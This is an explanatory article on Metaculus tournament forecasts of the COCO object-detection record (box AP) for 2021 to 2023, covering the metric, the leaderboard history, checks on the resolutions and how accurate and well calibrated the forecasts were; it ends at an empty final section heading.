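# Metaculus AI Progress Tournament forecasts of the best COCO object-detection score

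## What the questions asked and how the answer was measured

Object detection is a computer vision task in which a program locates the objects in a photograph, draws a box around each one and labels it, for example as a person, a dog or a bus. Researchers compare such programs on COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of labelled photographs. Its main score, box average precision (box AP), runs from 0 to 100. Between December 2020 and April 2021, users of the forecasting website Metaculus made probabilistic forecasts of what the best reported box AP would be at three later dates. The three questions were part of a prize contest called Forecasting AI Progress, also known as the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament.

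| Question | Opened | Closed | Target date | Answer (box AP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6439 | 13 December 2020 | 14 February 2021 | 14 June 2021 | 58.7 |
| 6440 | 13 January 2021 | 13 March 2021 | 14 January 2022 | 63.3 |
| 6566 | 14 February 2021 | 14 April 2021 | 14 February 2023 | 65.4 |

Forecasters could not change their forecasts after a question closed. The June 2021 question closed four months before its target date, the January 2022 question ten months before, and the February 2023 question 22 months before. The last column gives the resolution value, which is the number Metaculus entered as the correct answer.

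The series began with Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art object detection performance on COCO be* (2020), which asked about June 2021 and drew 35 forecasters. Metaculus reused the wording for the January 2022 question, which drew 30, and added "amongst all models" for the February 2023 question, which drew 31.

### The tournament

Open Philanthropy, a Californian grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, commissioned the forecasts in 2019, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), which the grantmaker published. The foundation Good Ventures lists a $100,000 contract with Metaculus from July 2019 in *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament* (2019). The organisers wrote on the tournament's main page, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Metaculus, 2020), that they wanted a massive dataset of forecasts over different time-frames to train models that combine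 individual forecasts well.

Prieto counted 111 questions in four categories: economic indicators such as share prices, counts of new research papers, computing power, and benchmark scores. The COCO questions were in the last category. Metaculus divided the contest into three rounds of about 30 questions each. Forecasts were for about six months ahead in the Maximum Likelihood round, 12 months in the Hill Climbing round and 24 months in the Deep Learning round. Each round had one COCO question. The contest officially started on 14 December 2020, but the June 2021 question had opened a day earlier.

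The prize fund was $50,000. The top five forecasters in each round shared $7,000 (Maximum Likelihood), $9,000 (Hill Climbing) or $7,500 (Deep Learning). Another $20,000 was for the five best forecasters across all rounds, and $6,500 was for essays on the long-term future of AI.

To be eligible for a round's prize, a participant had to forecast every question in it, "even the hard ones", as Metaculus put it in its answers to entrants. This is unusual, because users of a forecasting site normally pick the questions they know something about. Here, someone interested only in the share-price questions also had to forecast box AP, though a single forecast on each question was enough to qualify. Spread evenly, each round's own prize money comes to roughly $230 to $300 a question, which is a weak incentive to research object detection in depth.

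The incentive was even less clear for the February 2023 question. Metaculus told entrants that questions running beyond about mid-February 2022 would not count towards their performance, because it expected to pay out all the prizes by 2022. Yet the rules set aside $7,500 for a round made up of such questions. The tournament page gives 1 May 2023 as the end date, which suggests that the Deep Learning answers did count. A forecaster who had read only the earlier notice could reasonably have thought they would not.

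To encourage forecasters to explain their reasoning, Metaculus also required them to leave at least three comments across a round's questions to qualify for a prize in the Hill Climbing or Deep Learning round. Few of those comments were on the COCO questions, and the February 2023 question received two.

The French company Hypermind ran a parallel contest. ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023* (2021) announced 26 questions, open from 16 February to 9 April 2021, with about $7,000 in prizes. Open Philanthropy paid for this contest too, under a contract worth $121,124 according to Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* (2021). Metaculus barred its entrants from answering the same questions on Hypermind, so in principle the two groups of forecasters did not overlap.

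The expert opinion available to forecasters at the time was mixed. Stanford University's annual survey of AI, the AI Index (2021), came out in March 2021, when the January 2022 question was about to close and the February 2023 question was still open. The AI Index described performance as "starting to flatten" on some of the largest vision benchmarks, but in the same passage described object detection for video as maturing rapidly. Its manager, Saurabh Mishra, sat on the tournament's advisory board.

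### From boxes to a score

For each photograph, a detector produces a list of boxes, each with a class (COCO has 80) and a confidence score. Evaluation software then compares this list with the boxes that human annotators drew. Hugging Face's *Object Detection Leaderboard*, a guide to detection measures, explains the procedure in detail.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely a predicted box matches the true box. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

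Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector predicts a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share an area of 90 × 100 = 9,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 9,000 = 11,000 pixels. The IoU is therefore 9,000/11,000, or about 0.82.

Whether 0.82 is good enough depends on the threshold. An older benchmark, PASCAL VOC, used 0.50. COCO's organisers average the results at ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. *COCO detection evaluation metric*, which reproduces their instructions, gives this average as the primary measure for the COCO competition. The box in the example meets the seven thresholds from 0.50 to 0.80 and misses the other three. If there is only one detection and one object, average precision is 100 at those seven thresholds and 0 at the other three, so the score is 70.

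Because of the averaging, the score depends heavily on how accurately the box is placed. With the same object, an error of 5 pixels gives a score of 90 and an error of 20 pixels gives 40. At 34 pixels the IoU drops just below 0.50 and the score is zero, even though the detector has found the object and about two thirds of its box overlaps the correct one.

When there is more than one object, the order of the detections affects the score. At a given overlap threshold, the software ranks all the detections of one class by confidence and works down the list, computing precision and recall at each step. Precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all true objects found so far. A detection is correct if it has the right class and its overlap with a true box meets the threshold, provided no earlier detection has been matched to that box, so a second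 box around the same dog counts as a false alarm.

Average precision summarizes the whole list in one number. COCO's software uses 101 levels of recall, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each level, it finds the highest precision the detector reaches at that recall or above, then averages the 101 values.

Suppose there are two dogs, and the detector makes three detections, ranked by confidence: a correct one, a false alarm, and another correct one. Precision goes 1, 1/2, 2/3, while recall goes 0.5, 0.5, 1. The best precision is 1 for the 51 recall levels up to 0.50 and 2/3 for the remaining 50, so average precision is (51 + 50 × 2/3)/101 = 0.835, or 83.5 on the scale of 0 to 100. If the false alarm had ranked last, the score would have been 100. If it had ranked first, the score would have been 66.7. A detector can therefore raise its score without finding more objects, by giving higher confidence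 scores to its correct detections.

The software repeats this for all 80 classes and all ten thresholds, and box AP is the mean of the 800 results. Some papers and programs report it as a fraction of 1, while others, including the widely used detection library Detectron2, multiply it by 100, as Metaculus did. A box AP of 58.7 does not mean that a detector found 58.7% of the objects. Every class contributes equally to the mean, however often it appears in the photographs, so individual objects do not all carry the same weight.

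The word "box" distinguishes this score from the one for segmentations, which mark objects in COCO by tracing their outlines. COCO (2017) invited teams in that year's competition to submit either bounding boxes or segmentations. Average precision can be calculated for both, using the overlap of boxes for one and of outlines for the other, but the two scores are different numbers.

A detector's score also depends on which images it is tested on. COCO's organisers publish the correct boxes for the training and validation images but keep those for the test images secret. To get a score on the test set called test-dev, a team uploads its detections to an evaluation server, which runs the same scoring code. This prevents teams from tuning a detector directly against the answers, although they can still learn something from repeated submissions. Many papers also report scores on "minival", a validation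 set with public labels, so researchers can compute these scores on their own machines.

### Highest reported and best existing

The server returned scores to the teams that uploaded detections. The Metaculus questions relied on Papers with Code, a website (since closed) that gathered benchmark results from research papers into ranked tables, for the highest score worldwide. Byerly and colleagues, in a review of image-classification methods, called it the best known record of the state of the art in deep learning. Researchers and volunteers could enter results, and nobody at the site reran the models.

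Papers With Code 2, rebuilt from the original site's archive, keeps the original format. Each row gives a model's name, its score, the source paper and its date, a link to any published code, and a yes or no under "Extra Data". Its *Object Detection* listing has separate tables for test-dev and minival. Forecasters had to predict the highest box AP on test-dev that anyone would have reported by the target date.

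The best detector in existence may score higher than that. A company may have a better one and not disclose it. A team may publish a paper that nobody enters in the table, or may report results only on minival. Probably the most common reason is that a team has a working system and is still writing it up.

For the target date of 14 June 2021, the answer was 58.7. One of the reconstructed COCO tables lists two detectors with higher scores, DyHead at 60.3, from a paper dated 15 June, and Soft Teacher at 60.1, from a paper dated 16 June. The same detector scores slightly differently on test-dev and minival, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but both systems were surely running before the 14th. They were not counted because researchers posted the papers a day or two after the target date. Forecasters therefore had to predict both how good detectors would become and when researchers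 would publish.

### Which results counted

The surviving copies of the three question pages include the titles, dates and answers, but not the detailed resolution criteria, fine print or comments. The titles and the tournament rules are therefore the best guide to what counted. The titles give the benchmark, the measure and the date. They do not specify the test-dev split, or whether a result had to be in the table on the target date or only in a paper published by then. Metaculus had reserved the right to make the final decision in doubtful cases.

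The date on which Metaculus entered an answer could matter quite a lot, because the table of results kept growing. Metaculus entered the answers for June 2021 and February 2023 the day after the target date. It entered the January 2022 answer on 22 March, 67 days after the target date. Anyone who read the top row then without checking the dates could have picked up a result that did not exist in January.

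Extra training data means images from outside COCO's own training set. It usually makes for a better detector, so a record open to all models will tend to be higher than one restricted to models trained on COCO alone. "Amongst all models", in the February 2023 title, reads most naturally as allowing extra data. Metaculus was clearly aware of the distinction, because a companion question from the same round, Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on semantic segmentation on Cityscapes be* (2021), was limited to "models not trained on extra data". (Cityscapes is a benchmark of street scenes.) The two earlier COCO titles have neither phrase, so the plain reading is that any model qualified there too, but the wording leaves some doubt.

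Even the "Extra Data" column would not have settled every dispute. ViT-Adapter-L is marked "No" in the reconstructed table, although its full entry mentions "BEiT pretrain", an earlier training stage that normally uses images from outside COCO. Whoever filled in the column evidently did not always count pretraining as extra data.

Metaculus' COCO question 6248 never received a numerical answer. It had the same target date as question 6440 and almost the same title, but it asked for "average precision (AP)" without the word "box". It opened on 15 January 2021, two days after question 6440, and both closed on 13 March. Metaculus resolved question 6248 as ambiguous that day and gave no reason on the question's page. The missing word is an obvious possible reason, since COCO also has an average precision for outlines, but Metaculus may simply have wanted to remove a duplicate. A dispute over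 the result cannot have been the reason, because the target date was still ten months away.

By then 25 people had forecast on it. Their median was 56.1, about three points below the crowd's median on question 6440, although most readers would have taken the two questions to be the same. Under the tournament rules, an ambiguous question no longer counted toward the participation requirement, so anyone who had skipped it could still win a prize.

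## How the record rose and where each answer came from

The highest reported box AP on COCO's test-dev images rose from 57.3 in December 2020 to 65.4 in November 2022. The dates below are when each paper was first posted, according to OpenCodePapers, an archived copy of the Papers with Code leaderboard.

| Paper first posted | Detector | Box AP | Equals Metaculus' answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2020 | Copy-Paste | 57.3 | |
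| 25 March 2021 | Swin-L | 58.7 | June 2021 |
| 15 June 2021 | DyHead | 60.6 | |
| 16 June 2021 | Soft Teacher | 61.3 | |
| 18 November 2021 | SwinV2-G | 63.1 | |
| 7 March 2022 | DINO | 63.3 | January 2022 |
| 27 May 2022 | FD-SwinV2-G | 64.2 | |
| 7 November 2022 | Group DETR v2 | 64.5 | |
| 10 November 2022 | InternImage-H | 65.4 | February 2023 |

Each of the three answers matches a score in the table, but the January 2022 answer matches a paper that came out in March.

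### What raised the score

*Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation* (Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues, 2020) came out on the day Metaculus opened its first COCO question. The researchers cut labelled objects out of one photograph and pasted them at random into another. This produces new training images with almost no extra work, though the objects may be the wrong size relative to each other. They also had a trained detector label about 730,000 more images and then trained on those labels, a method called self-training. Their score of 57.3 was 1.5 points above the previous best in the literature.

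Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that entrants in COCO's 2019 competitions had reported better results than this. No 2019 row in OpenCodePapers is above 53.3, so those entries apparently never reached the leaderboard.

The next record came from a new backbone, the part of a detector that turns an image into numerical features. A second part, the head, uses those features to place and label boxes. Most earlier backbones were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) instead used a transformer, the type of network already dominant in language processing. Its transformer divides the image into patches and compares them with one another.

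Comparing every patch of an image with every other takes a lot of computation. An image of 800 × 800 pixels has 40,000 patches of 4 × 4 pixels, which makes 1.6 billion comparisons. Swin only compares patches within windows of 7 × 7 patches, which makes 49 comparisons per patch and about 2 million in total. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of patches rather than to its square, which makes the large images used in detection practical. The next layer shifts the windows so that information can cross their borders.

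Swin-L, the large version, scored 58.7, which was 1.4 points above the previous record of 57.3. Liu and colleagues reported a gain of 2.7 points because they compared it with Copy-Paste trained without external data.

*Dynamic Head* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a new head, DyHead, and its results give a rough idea of how much the backbone and the extra data each mattered. With a convolutional backbone, DyHead scored 54.0. According to OpenCodePapers, it scored 58.7 with Swin-L, equal to the existing record, and 60.6 after self-training on extra images. The change of backbone therefore added 4.7 points and the extra data 1.9. Some of the 4.7 may be due to Swin-L's larger size and more extensive pretraining rather than to its transformer architecture.

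Soft Teacher also used extra images. In *End-to-End Semi-Supervised Object Detection with Soft Teacher*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two copies of a detector together, a teacher that labels unlabelled photographs and a student that learns from those labels. The teacher is a running average of the student, so its labels improve as training goes on. This raised a Swin-L detector's score from 58.9 to 60.4. Pretraining on Objects365, another collection of labelled photographs, raised it to 61.3.

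SwinV2-G raised the score mainly by being larger. In the original Swin, the values passed between layers grew so much as the network was enlarged that a version with 658 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) failed to complete its training. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) fixed this in *Swin Transformer V2* by rescaling each block's output before adding it to the running total. They then trained SwinV2-G, with 3 billion parameters, and it scored 63.1, which was 1.8 points above Soft Teacher.

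All four of these 2021 records came from teams at Microsoft, and the last three used a version of Microsoft's Swin. The timing of new records that year therefore depended a lot on when a few related teams finished their papers.

DINO beat SwinV2-G by only 0.2 points, but with a model about one fifteenth the size. It belongs to a family of detectors called DETR, which use a transformer to predict the whole set of boxes directly. Older detectors produce many overlapping candidates and need a hand-designed step to remove the duplicates. In *DINO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) improved the training by giving the network true boxes with small random errors to correct and boxes with larger errors to reject. This taught it to avoid placing several boxes on one object.

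Zhang and colleagues pretrained their detector, DINO, on 1.7 million annotated images from the public Objects365 dataset. They reported that SwinV2-G had used 70 million privately collected images, and that Florence, a Microsoft model that scored 62.4 in November 2021, had used 900 million image-text pairs. They believed DINO was the first detector of its kind to lead the COCO table.

SwinV2-G took the record again in May 2022, when *Contrastive Learning Rivals Masked Image Modeling in Fine-tuning via Feature Distillation* (2022) raised its score by 1.1 points to 64.2. The paper used feature distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the internal features of another that has already been trained.

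Then, in eleven days of November 2022, researchers posted four papers with listed scores above 64.2. Group DETR v2 had 64.5, InternImage-H 65.4, and EVA 64.7, and a paper on the M3I pretraining method also reported 65.4 using InternImage-H. The papers probably appeared so close together because researchers submit to CVPR, one of the main computer vision conferences, in November. SwinV2-G had also appeared in November.

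InternImage-H has a convolutional backbone, which makes it harder to credit transformers with all of this progress. *InternImage* (2022) reports 2.18 billion parameters for the COCO version and 427 million training images. Scale, in parameters or images, is the most consistent factor across the two years, and DINO is the main exception.

### The answer for June 2021

The June 2021 answer, 58.7, is Swin-L's score. The paper came out on 25 March, nearly six weeks after forecasting closed and well before the target date of 14 June. There is no reason to doubt the answer.

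Dai and colleagues posted DyHead at 17:55 UTC on 15 June, just too late to count. Their first version reported 60.6. (The 60.3 given earlier for DyHead is from a different table.) Metaculus entered its answer the same day. If the target date had been one day later, the answer would have been 1.9 points higher, which is more than the 1.4-point increase since the question opened, and the crowd's error would have been considerably larger.

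Soft Teacher followed on 16 June. The first version of the paper seems to have reported only a score of 60.4, with the Objects365 result of 61.3 added in a revision. If so, DyHead's 60.6 was still the record on 16 June, and a target date two days later would have given the same answer. The 61.3 was public by November at the latest, because SwinV2-G's stated gain of 1.8 points is measured from it.

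### The answer for January 2022

Metaculus resolved the January 2022 question at 63.3. DINO is the only paper with that score that fits the dates. Zhang and colleagues posted it on 7 March 2022, 52 days after the target date, and Metaculus entered the answer on 22 March.

The record on 14 January seems to have been 63.1, from SwinV2-G. A Chinese blog post, *基于COCO数据集验证的目标检测算法天梯排行榜* ("Ranking of object-detection algorithms tested on COCO"), reproduces the leaderboard from early 2022. SwinV2-G is at the top with 63.1, and DINO is absent. The copy includes DAT-S, from a paper dated 3 January 2022, so it was made after that date and probably before DINO appeared in March.

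OpenCodePapers is consistent with this. A paper's scores cannot become public before the paper exists, so the dates in the archive set an upper limit on the score known at any time. Among rows dated up to 14 January 2022, the highest score is 63.1.

The simplest explanation is that DINO's score was counted by mistake because the question was resolved late. Alternatively, Zhang and colleagues could have had a score on COCO's evaluation server before they wrote the paper, or the fine print could have allowed later results, though the question's title specifies performance "at 2022-01-14". On the surviving evidence, the answer looks 0.2 points too high.

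The apparent mistake matters very little for judging the forecasts, because both numbers are far above the crowd's median of 59.3. Two training runs of much the same detector can also differ by as much as this. The Swin-L detector that Xu and colleagues started from scored 58.9, while the original Swin paper reported 58.7.

### The answer for February 2023 and the dates in the archive

Meta, which owned Papers with Code, closed the site in July 2025. The site's data are still available under a licence that allows reuse. Papers With Code 2 has 742 object-detection benchmarks, but OpenCodePapers is more useful for checking the Metaculus answers because of its dates.

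An obvious check is to take the highest archived score dated on or before each target date. The results are below.

| Target date | Highest archived score dated by then | Metaculus' answer |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2021 | 58.7 | 58.7 |
| 14 January 2022 | 63.1 | 63.3 |
| 14 February 2023 | 66.0 | 65.4 |

On this test, the February 2023 answer looks 0.6 points too low. The score of 66.0 belongs to the Co-DETR detector, whose row is dated 22 November 2022, almost three months before the target date.

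The date on the leaderboard is the day researchers first posted the paper, but contributors could enter a better score from a later revision under that same date. The surviving version of *DETRs with Collaborative Hybrid Assignments Training* (2022), the paper on Co-DETR, compares the detector with EVA-02, a model released in March 2023. That version must therefore be later than the target date, and the 66.0 very probably first appeared in it. If so, Metaculus was right not to count the score.

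Another row has a score of 65.5, for InternImage-H with M3I pretraining. It is dated 10 November 2022, the date of the original InternImage paper, but the M3I paper only appeared on 17 November, so this score too probably comes from a revision. It is unclear whether the revision was public by 14 February 2023. If it was, the answer should have been 65.5, which differs from the recorded answer by 0.1.

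The 65.4 figure itself is well supported. The InternImage paper reports it for InternImage-H, and the M3I row, dated a week later, lists the same score. Both papers came out three months before the target date.

FocalNet-H is another misleading row. OpenCodePapers lists it at 64.4 with the date 22 March 2022, which would make it the record two months before FD-SwinV2-G reached 64.2. But this version uses the DINO detector, which had come out only 15 days earlier. It is much more likely that the FocalNet team added the result later in the year, so the timeline above leaves it out.

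Contributors also changed rows in other ways. The blog's copy of the leaderboard gives YOLOR-D6 a score of 57.3, while OpenCodePapers gives it 55.4. The blog's copy also omits Copy-Paste's score of 57.3 and lists only a weaker version at 54.8. An archived leaderboard is a good guide to which detectors exist and roughly how they compare, but finding the record on a particular day requires checking the versions of the papers available then.

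### The slowdown after 2023

From December 2020 to November 2022 the record rose by 8.1 points, or about 4 points a year. It has hardly risen since. The highest score in OpenCodePapers is still Co-DETR's 66.0, probably from 2023. Among papers first posted after 2022, the best result there is 65.1, from September 2023.

The only sources for more recent results are aggregators. CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmarks, ranks a model called ScyllaNet first in its 2026 table with 66.1, followed by four entries at 66.0. The table may be unreliable. It dates DINO's 63.3 to 2025, three years too late, and credits Co-DETR's 66.0 to a version with a Swin-L backbone, which scored 64.8 according to OpenCodePapers. Even if the 66.1 is right, the record has risen by only 0.7 points in more than three years.

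The pace had dropped before then. If SwinV2-G's 63.1 is the correct figure for January 2022, the record rose by 4.4 points in the seven months between the first two target dates and by only 2.3 points in the following thirteen.

One likely cause is errors in COCO's own labels. Singh and colleagues (2024), who produced a corrected version called COCO-ReM, found that the original annotators had treated partly hidden objects inconsistently and left some objects unlabelled. If a detector correctly finds an unlabelled banana, the detection is counted as a false positive, and a better detector will find more such objects. The test-dev labels are secret, so outsiders cannot count the errors in them, but they presumably have similar faults.

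Small errors in the position of the labelled boxes also lower scores. *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations* (2022) reports that moving boxes by a single pixel cut a detector's score by 8.4%, and by 23.1% for small objects. A one-pixel shift has the same effect on a box 10 pixels wide as the 10-pixel shift had on the 100-pixel box in the earlier example. An annotator can easily misplace the box around a distant bird by a pixel, which lowers even a perfect detector's score.

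The best detectors' scores are consistent with this. EVA, at 64.7 overall, scores 81.9 at the loosest overlap threshold, and 77.9 on large objects but only 48.5 on small ones. It therefore loses many of its points on precise placement and small objects, where label errors affect scores most. But small objects are also harder to detect, and none of these studies establishes the highest achievable score, so the evidence does not show that COCO scores have reached their ceiling.

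Researchers may also have lost interest. Several later entries in OpenCodePapers are models with broader aims. Grounding DINO (63.0, March 2023), for example, looks for whatever objects a text describes rather than only COCO's 80 classes. A team building such a model has little reason to work for months on another 0.2 points of box AP. Making models larger had also stopped being a reliable way to set a record, since Co-DETR reached 66.0 with 304 million parameters, about a seventh as many as InternImage-H.

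Some recent results are probably missing from the public tables because Papers with Code closed. The closure cannot explain most of the slowdown, because the site stayed open for more than two years after the February 2023 question resolved, and contributors were still adding 2024 detectors that scored well below the record.

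## What forecasters predicted and how far off they were

The crowd's median forecast was too low on all three questions. Going by Metaculus' own best estimate when each question closed, it was too low by 1.3 points of box AP for June 2021, 4.4 for January 2022 and 1.9 for February 2023. But forecasters were far more confident on some questions than on others, and they had considered the smallest error, for June 2021, the least likely.

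### Two ways of combining forecasts

Forecasters on questions like these draw a probability distribution over the possible answers, using sliders to set its peak and width. Metaculus lets them combine up to five such curves, so someone could put most of their probability on no change and the rest on a big jump.

Metaculus then combined the distributions in two ways. The public one, the community prediction, is a median of each forecaster's latest forecast that gives newer forecasts more weight. Metaculus numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. With 35 forecasters, as on the June 2021 question, the newest forecast counts about 136 times as much as the oldest, and the newest seven have just over half of the total weight.

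The Metaculus prediction was a proprietary alternative, which the site retired in November 2024. It gave more weight to forecasters with better records. Metaculus staff explained that it also "extremised" the combined forecast, making it more confident to correct for biases they believed people generally have. Prieto analysed the tournament using the Metaculus prediction as it stood when each question closed.

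### The forecasts and the answers

The quartiles and first median in the table below come from the Metaculus prediction at close. The outcome percentile is the share of that predicted distribution below the actual result. A figure of 50% would mean the result matched the median, and a high figure means that forecasters underestimated progress.

| Target date | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Community median | Answer | Outcome percentile |
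|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 35 | 57.32 | 57.36 | 57.61 | 57.5 | 58.7 | 97% |
| January 2022 | 30 | 57.59 | 58.86 | 62.07 | 59.3 | 63.3 | 93% |
| February 2023 | 31 | 60.93 | 63.49 | 66.20 | 62.8 | 65.4 | 78% |

The Metaculus prediction implied only about a 3% chance of a record above 58.7 for June 2021 and about a 7% chance of one above 63.3 for January 2022.

The February 2023 figures are slightly inconsistent. If the upper quartile was 66.20, less than 75% of the distribution was below the actual record of 65.4, but the recorded percentile is 78%. Linear interpolation between the median and the upper quartile gives about 68%. The two figures may come from slightly different versions of the forecast. The discrepancy matters little, because 65.4 was well within the range forecasters thought possible, whether it fell inside the middle half of the distribution, as the quartiles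 imply, or just outside it, as the percentile implies.

Weighting forecasters by their past records did not clearly improve accuracy. The community median was closer to the actual score than the weighted forecast for June 2021 (1.2 points too low) and January 2022 (4.0), but further away for February 2023 (2.6). Three questions are weak evidence about which method is better.

The community prediction also gave more probability to a high answer in January 2022. Its upper quartile was 61.92, and Metaculus shows 12.5% of the probability above 65. The answer of 63.3 was therefore between the 75th and 87.5th percentiles of the community's distribution, which is less surprising than the 93% in the table.

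### Expected and actual gains

Forecasters could look up the existing record, so the harder part was predicting how much it would rise. Subtracting the record when the question closed from both the forecast and the answer gives the predicted and actual rises.

| Target date | Record at close | Expected gain | Actual gain | Expected as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 57.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 4% |
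| January 2022 | 57.3 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 26% |
| February 2023 | 58.7 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 71% |

The expected gain here is the median of the Metaculus prediction minus the record. The average gain would be somewhat higher for January 2022, because that distribution had a long upper tail. The pattern is the same with the community median, which gives expected gains of 0.2, 2.0 and 4.1 points, or 15%, 33% and 61% of the actual gains.

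A forecast of no change would have been 1.4 points too low for June 2021, 6.0 for January 2022 and 6.7 for February 2023. The crowd's error was barely smaller for June 2021, about a quarter smaller for January 2022 and more than two thirds smaller for February 2023.

The January 2022 forecast looked too low almost immediately. When the question closed on 13 March 2021, forecasters expected the record to rise by 1.6 points over the next ten months. Twelve days later, Swin-L raised it by 1.4 points, so the forecast could be right only if the record barely rose again before January.

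Forecasters predicting the February 2023 score had an advantage because their question stayed open until 14 April, which gave them almost three weeks to take Swin-L into account. They expected the record to rise by about 0.22 points a month, compared with 0.16 in the January 2022 forecast and less than 0.02 in the June 2021 forecast. The actual rates were 0.30, 0.60 and 0.35. Forecasters expected faster progress over longer periods, but even their highest forecast rate was below the lowest actual rate.

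The record on the target date was probably 63.1. If Metaculus had resolved the January 2022 question at that score, the median would have been 4.2 points too low instead of 4.4, and the crowd would have expected 27% of the actual gain instead of 26%. The outcome would still have been at about the 90th percentile, estimated by linear interpolation between the upper quartile and the recorded value.

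### Too low and too narrow

A probability forecast can go wrong because its median is too far from the answer or because its distribution is too narrow for what the forecaster knows. One simple check is to divide the median's error by the width of the middle half of the distribution.

For June 2021, the median forecast was 1.34 points too low and the middle half was 0.29 points wide, so the error was 4.6 times the width. For January 2022, the error and the width were almost equal, at 4.44 and 4.48 points. For February 2023, the error was 1.91 points, about 0.4 times the width of 5.27 points.

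The main fault in the June 2021 forecast was that it was too narrow. Its error of 1.3 points was not large, given that the record later rose by 4.4 points in seven months. But forecasters had put half of their probability on a gain of less than 0.1 points, and three quarters on a gain of about 0.3 or less. If they had kept the same median but spread their probability as widely around it as they did for January 2022, the upper quartile would have been 60.6, and the actual result of 58.7 would have been unremarkable.

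The community prediction for the same question had a slightly wider interquartile range, at 0.5 points (57.35 to 57.85) compared with 0.29 for the Metaculus prediction. The difference is what one would expect if extremising had made an overconfident crowd forecast more overconfident, but the extra weight given to certain forecasters could also have caused it.

In January 2022 the larger problem was that the median was too low. The distribution was fairly wide, and the result was 1.2 points above its upper quartile. The lower end was still overconfident. The lower quartile of 57.59 implied a one in four chance that the record would rise by less than 0.3 points in ten months, but it rose by about 6.

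The February 2023 forecast was the best of the three. Its median was somewhat too low, but the actual score fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution. A well-calibrated forecaster, whose stated probabilities match how often things happen, should see about half of all answers fall outside that range, so the low median is not a sign of a fault.

### Log scores at close

Scoring rules combine accuracy and confidence in one number. The one Prieto used is the log score, which depends on how much probability a forecast has in the immediate neighbourhood of the answer. (This is the probability density, or probability per point of box AP.) The score compares that density with the density of a uniform guess, one that spreads probability evenly over the range of answers the question allows:

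log score = log₂(forecast density at the answer ÷ uniform density at the answer)

A score of 0 matches the uniform guess, 1 means the forecast gave the right answer twice the density that the uniform guess did, and −1 means half. Confident mistakes score very badly because the logarithm falls without limit as the density approaches zero. The scoring rule is also proper, meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe.

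The meaning of the scores depends on the base of the logarithm. Prieto described the score in base 2 when replying to a reader, so his own figures presumably use base 2 too. The table converts the scores on that assumption and also shows the results for natural logarithms as a check.

| Target date | Log score at close | Density relative to a uniform guess (base 2) | The same with natural logarithms |
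|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | −2.61 | 16% | 7% |
| January 2022 | −2.17 | 22% | 11% |
| February 2023 | −0.17 | 89% | 84% |

On either reading, all three forecasts did worse than a uniform guess, the first two by a lot and the February 2023 forecast by very little. They were also poor compared with the tournament overall, where Prieto found an average log score of 0.701 and about 70% of scores above zero.

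The February 2023 forecast has a negative score, even though the answer was close to the middle of it, because forecasters had spread their probability so widely that no single value had a very high density. A uniform guess is also harder to beat than it sounds, because it covers only the range chosen by the question writer, and a sensible range already rules out most of the scale from 0 to 100. For June 2021 the range ended at 62, and a uniform guess would have put about six times as much probability near 58.7 as the Metaculus prediction did.

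A negative score on one question also doesn't prove that the forecast was bad. Peter Mühlbacher, a researcher at Metaculus, illustrated this in a reply to Prieto with the example of rolling two dice. The total can take eleven values, so a uniform guess gives each about 9%. Someone who knows the exact odds gives less than that to 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12, and will therefore score below the uniform guess on a third of all rolls. The February 2023 score is easy to excuse in this way, but −2.61 is harder to excuse because the worst possible score in the dice example, for a total of 2 or 12, is about −1.7.

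### Baseline and peer scores

Metaculus also gives baseline and peer scores for the community prediction on the June 2021 and January 2022 questions. The baseline scores of −8.2 and −49.9 are worse than chance, but the peer scores of 5.7 and 8.7 are better than average.

A baseline score measures a forecast against chance. For a numerical question, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it as 50 times the difference between the natural log of the forecast's density and that of a nearly uniform guess. The peer score compares a forecast with the others on the same question, and is 100 times the difference between its log score and their average log score.

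Suppose three people forecast, and their densities at the correct answer are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 times the baseline. All three did worse than chance. An aggregate with the middle density, 0.5, gets a baseline score of −35, but its peer score is +38 because the person at 0.1 greatly lowers the average log score. A median will usually have a positive peer score because extreme forecasts affect it less than they affect the average.

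The COCO scores are a milder version of this. For June 2021, the combined forecast had a baseline score of −8.2, which means it gave the actual result 85% of the baseline's probability density. For January 2022, the score was −49.9, or 37% of the baseline density. The peer scores show that these densities were 6% and 9% higher than the typical (geometric mean) forecaster's, which puts the average forecaster's baseline scores at roughly −11 and −54. Combining the forecasts helped a little, but it could not remove an error that most of the forecasters shared.

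January 2022 has a much worse baseline score than June 2021, even though its log score at close is better. One reason is that the two scores measure different aggregate forecasts, and the Metaculus prediction was the narrower of the two for June 2021. Another is that baseline scores are averaged over the whole two months a question was open, so they include early forecasts. If forecasters started with wide distributions for June 2021 and narrowed them as weeks passed without a new record, the average would be better than the final score.

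Neither score decided who won the prize money. Metaculus used a points system as its main score until late 2023, by which time all three questions had resolved. That system rewarded forecasters both for being right and for being "more right than the community", so an entrant could earn points on the COCO questions just by expecting somewhat more progress than everyone else.

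## Why the forecasts were low and whether that shows a bias

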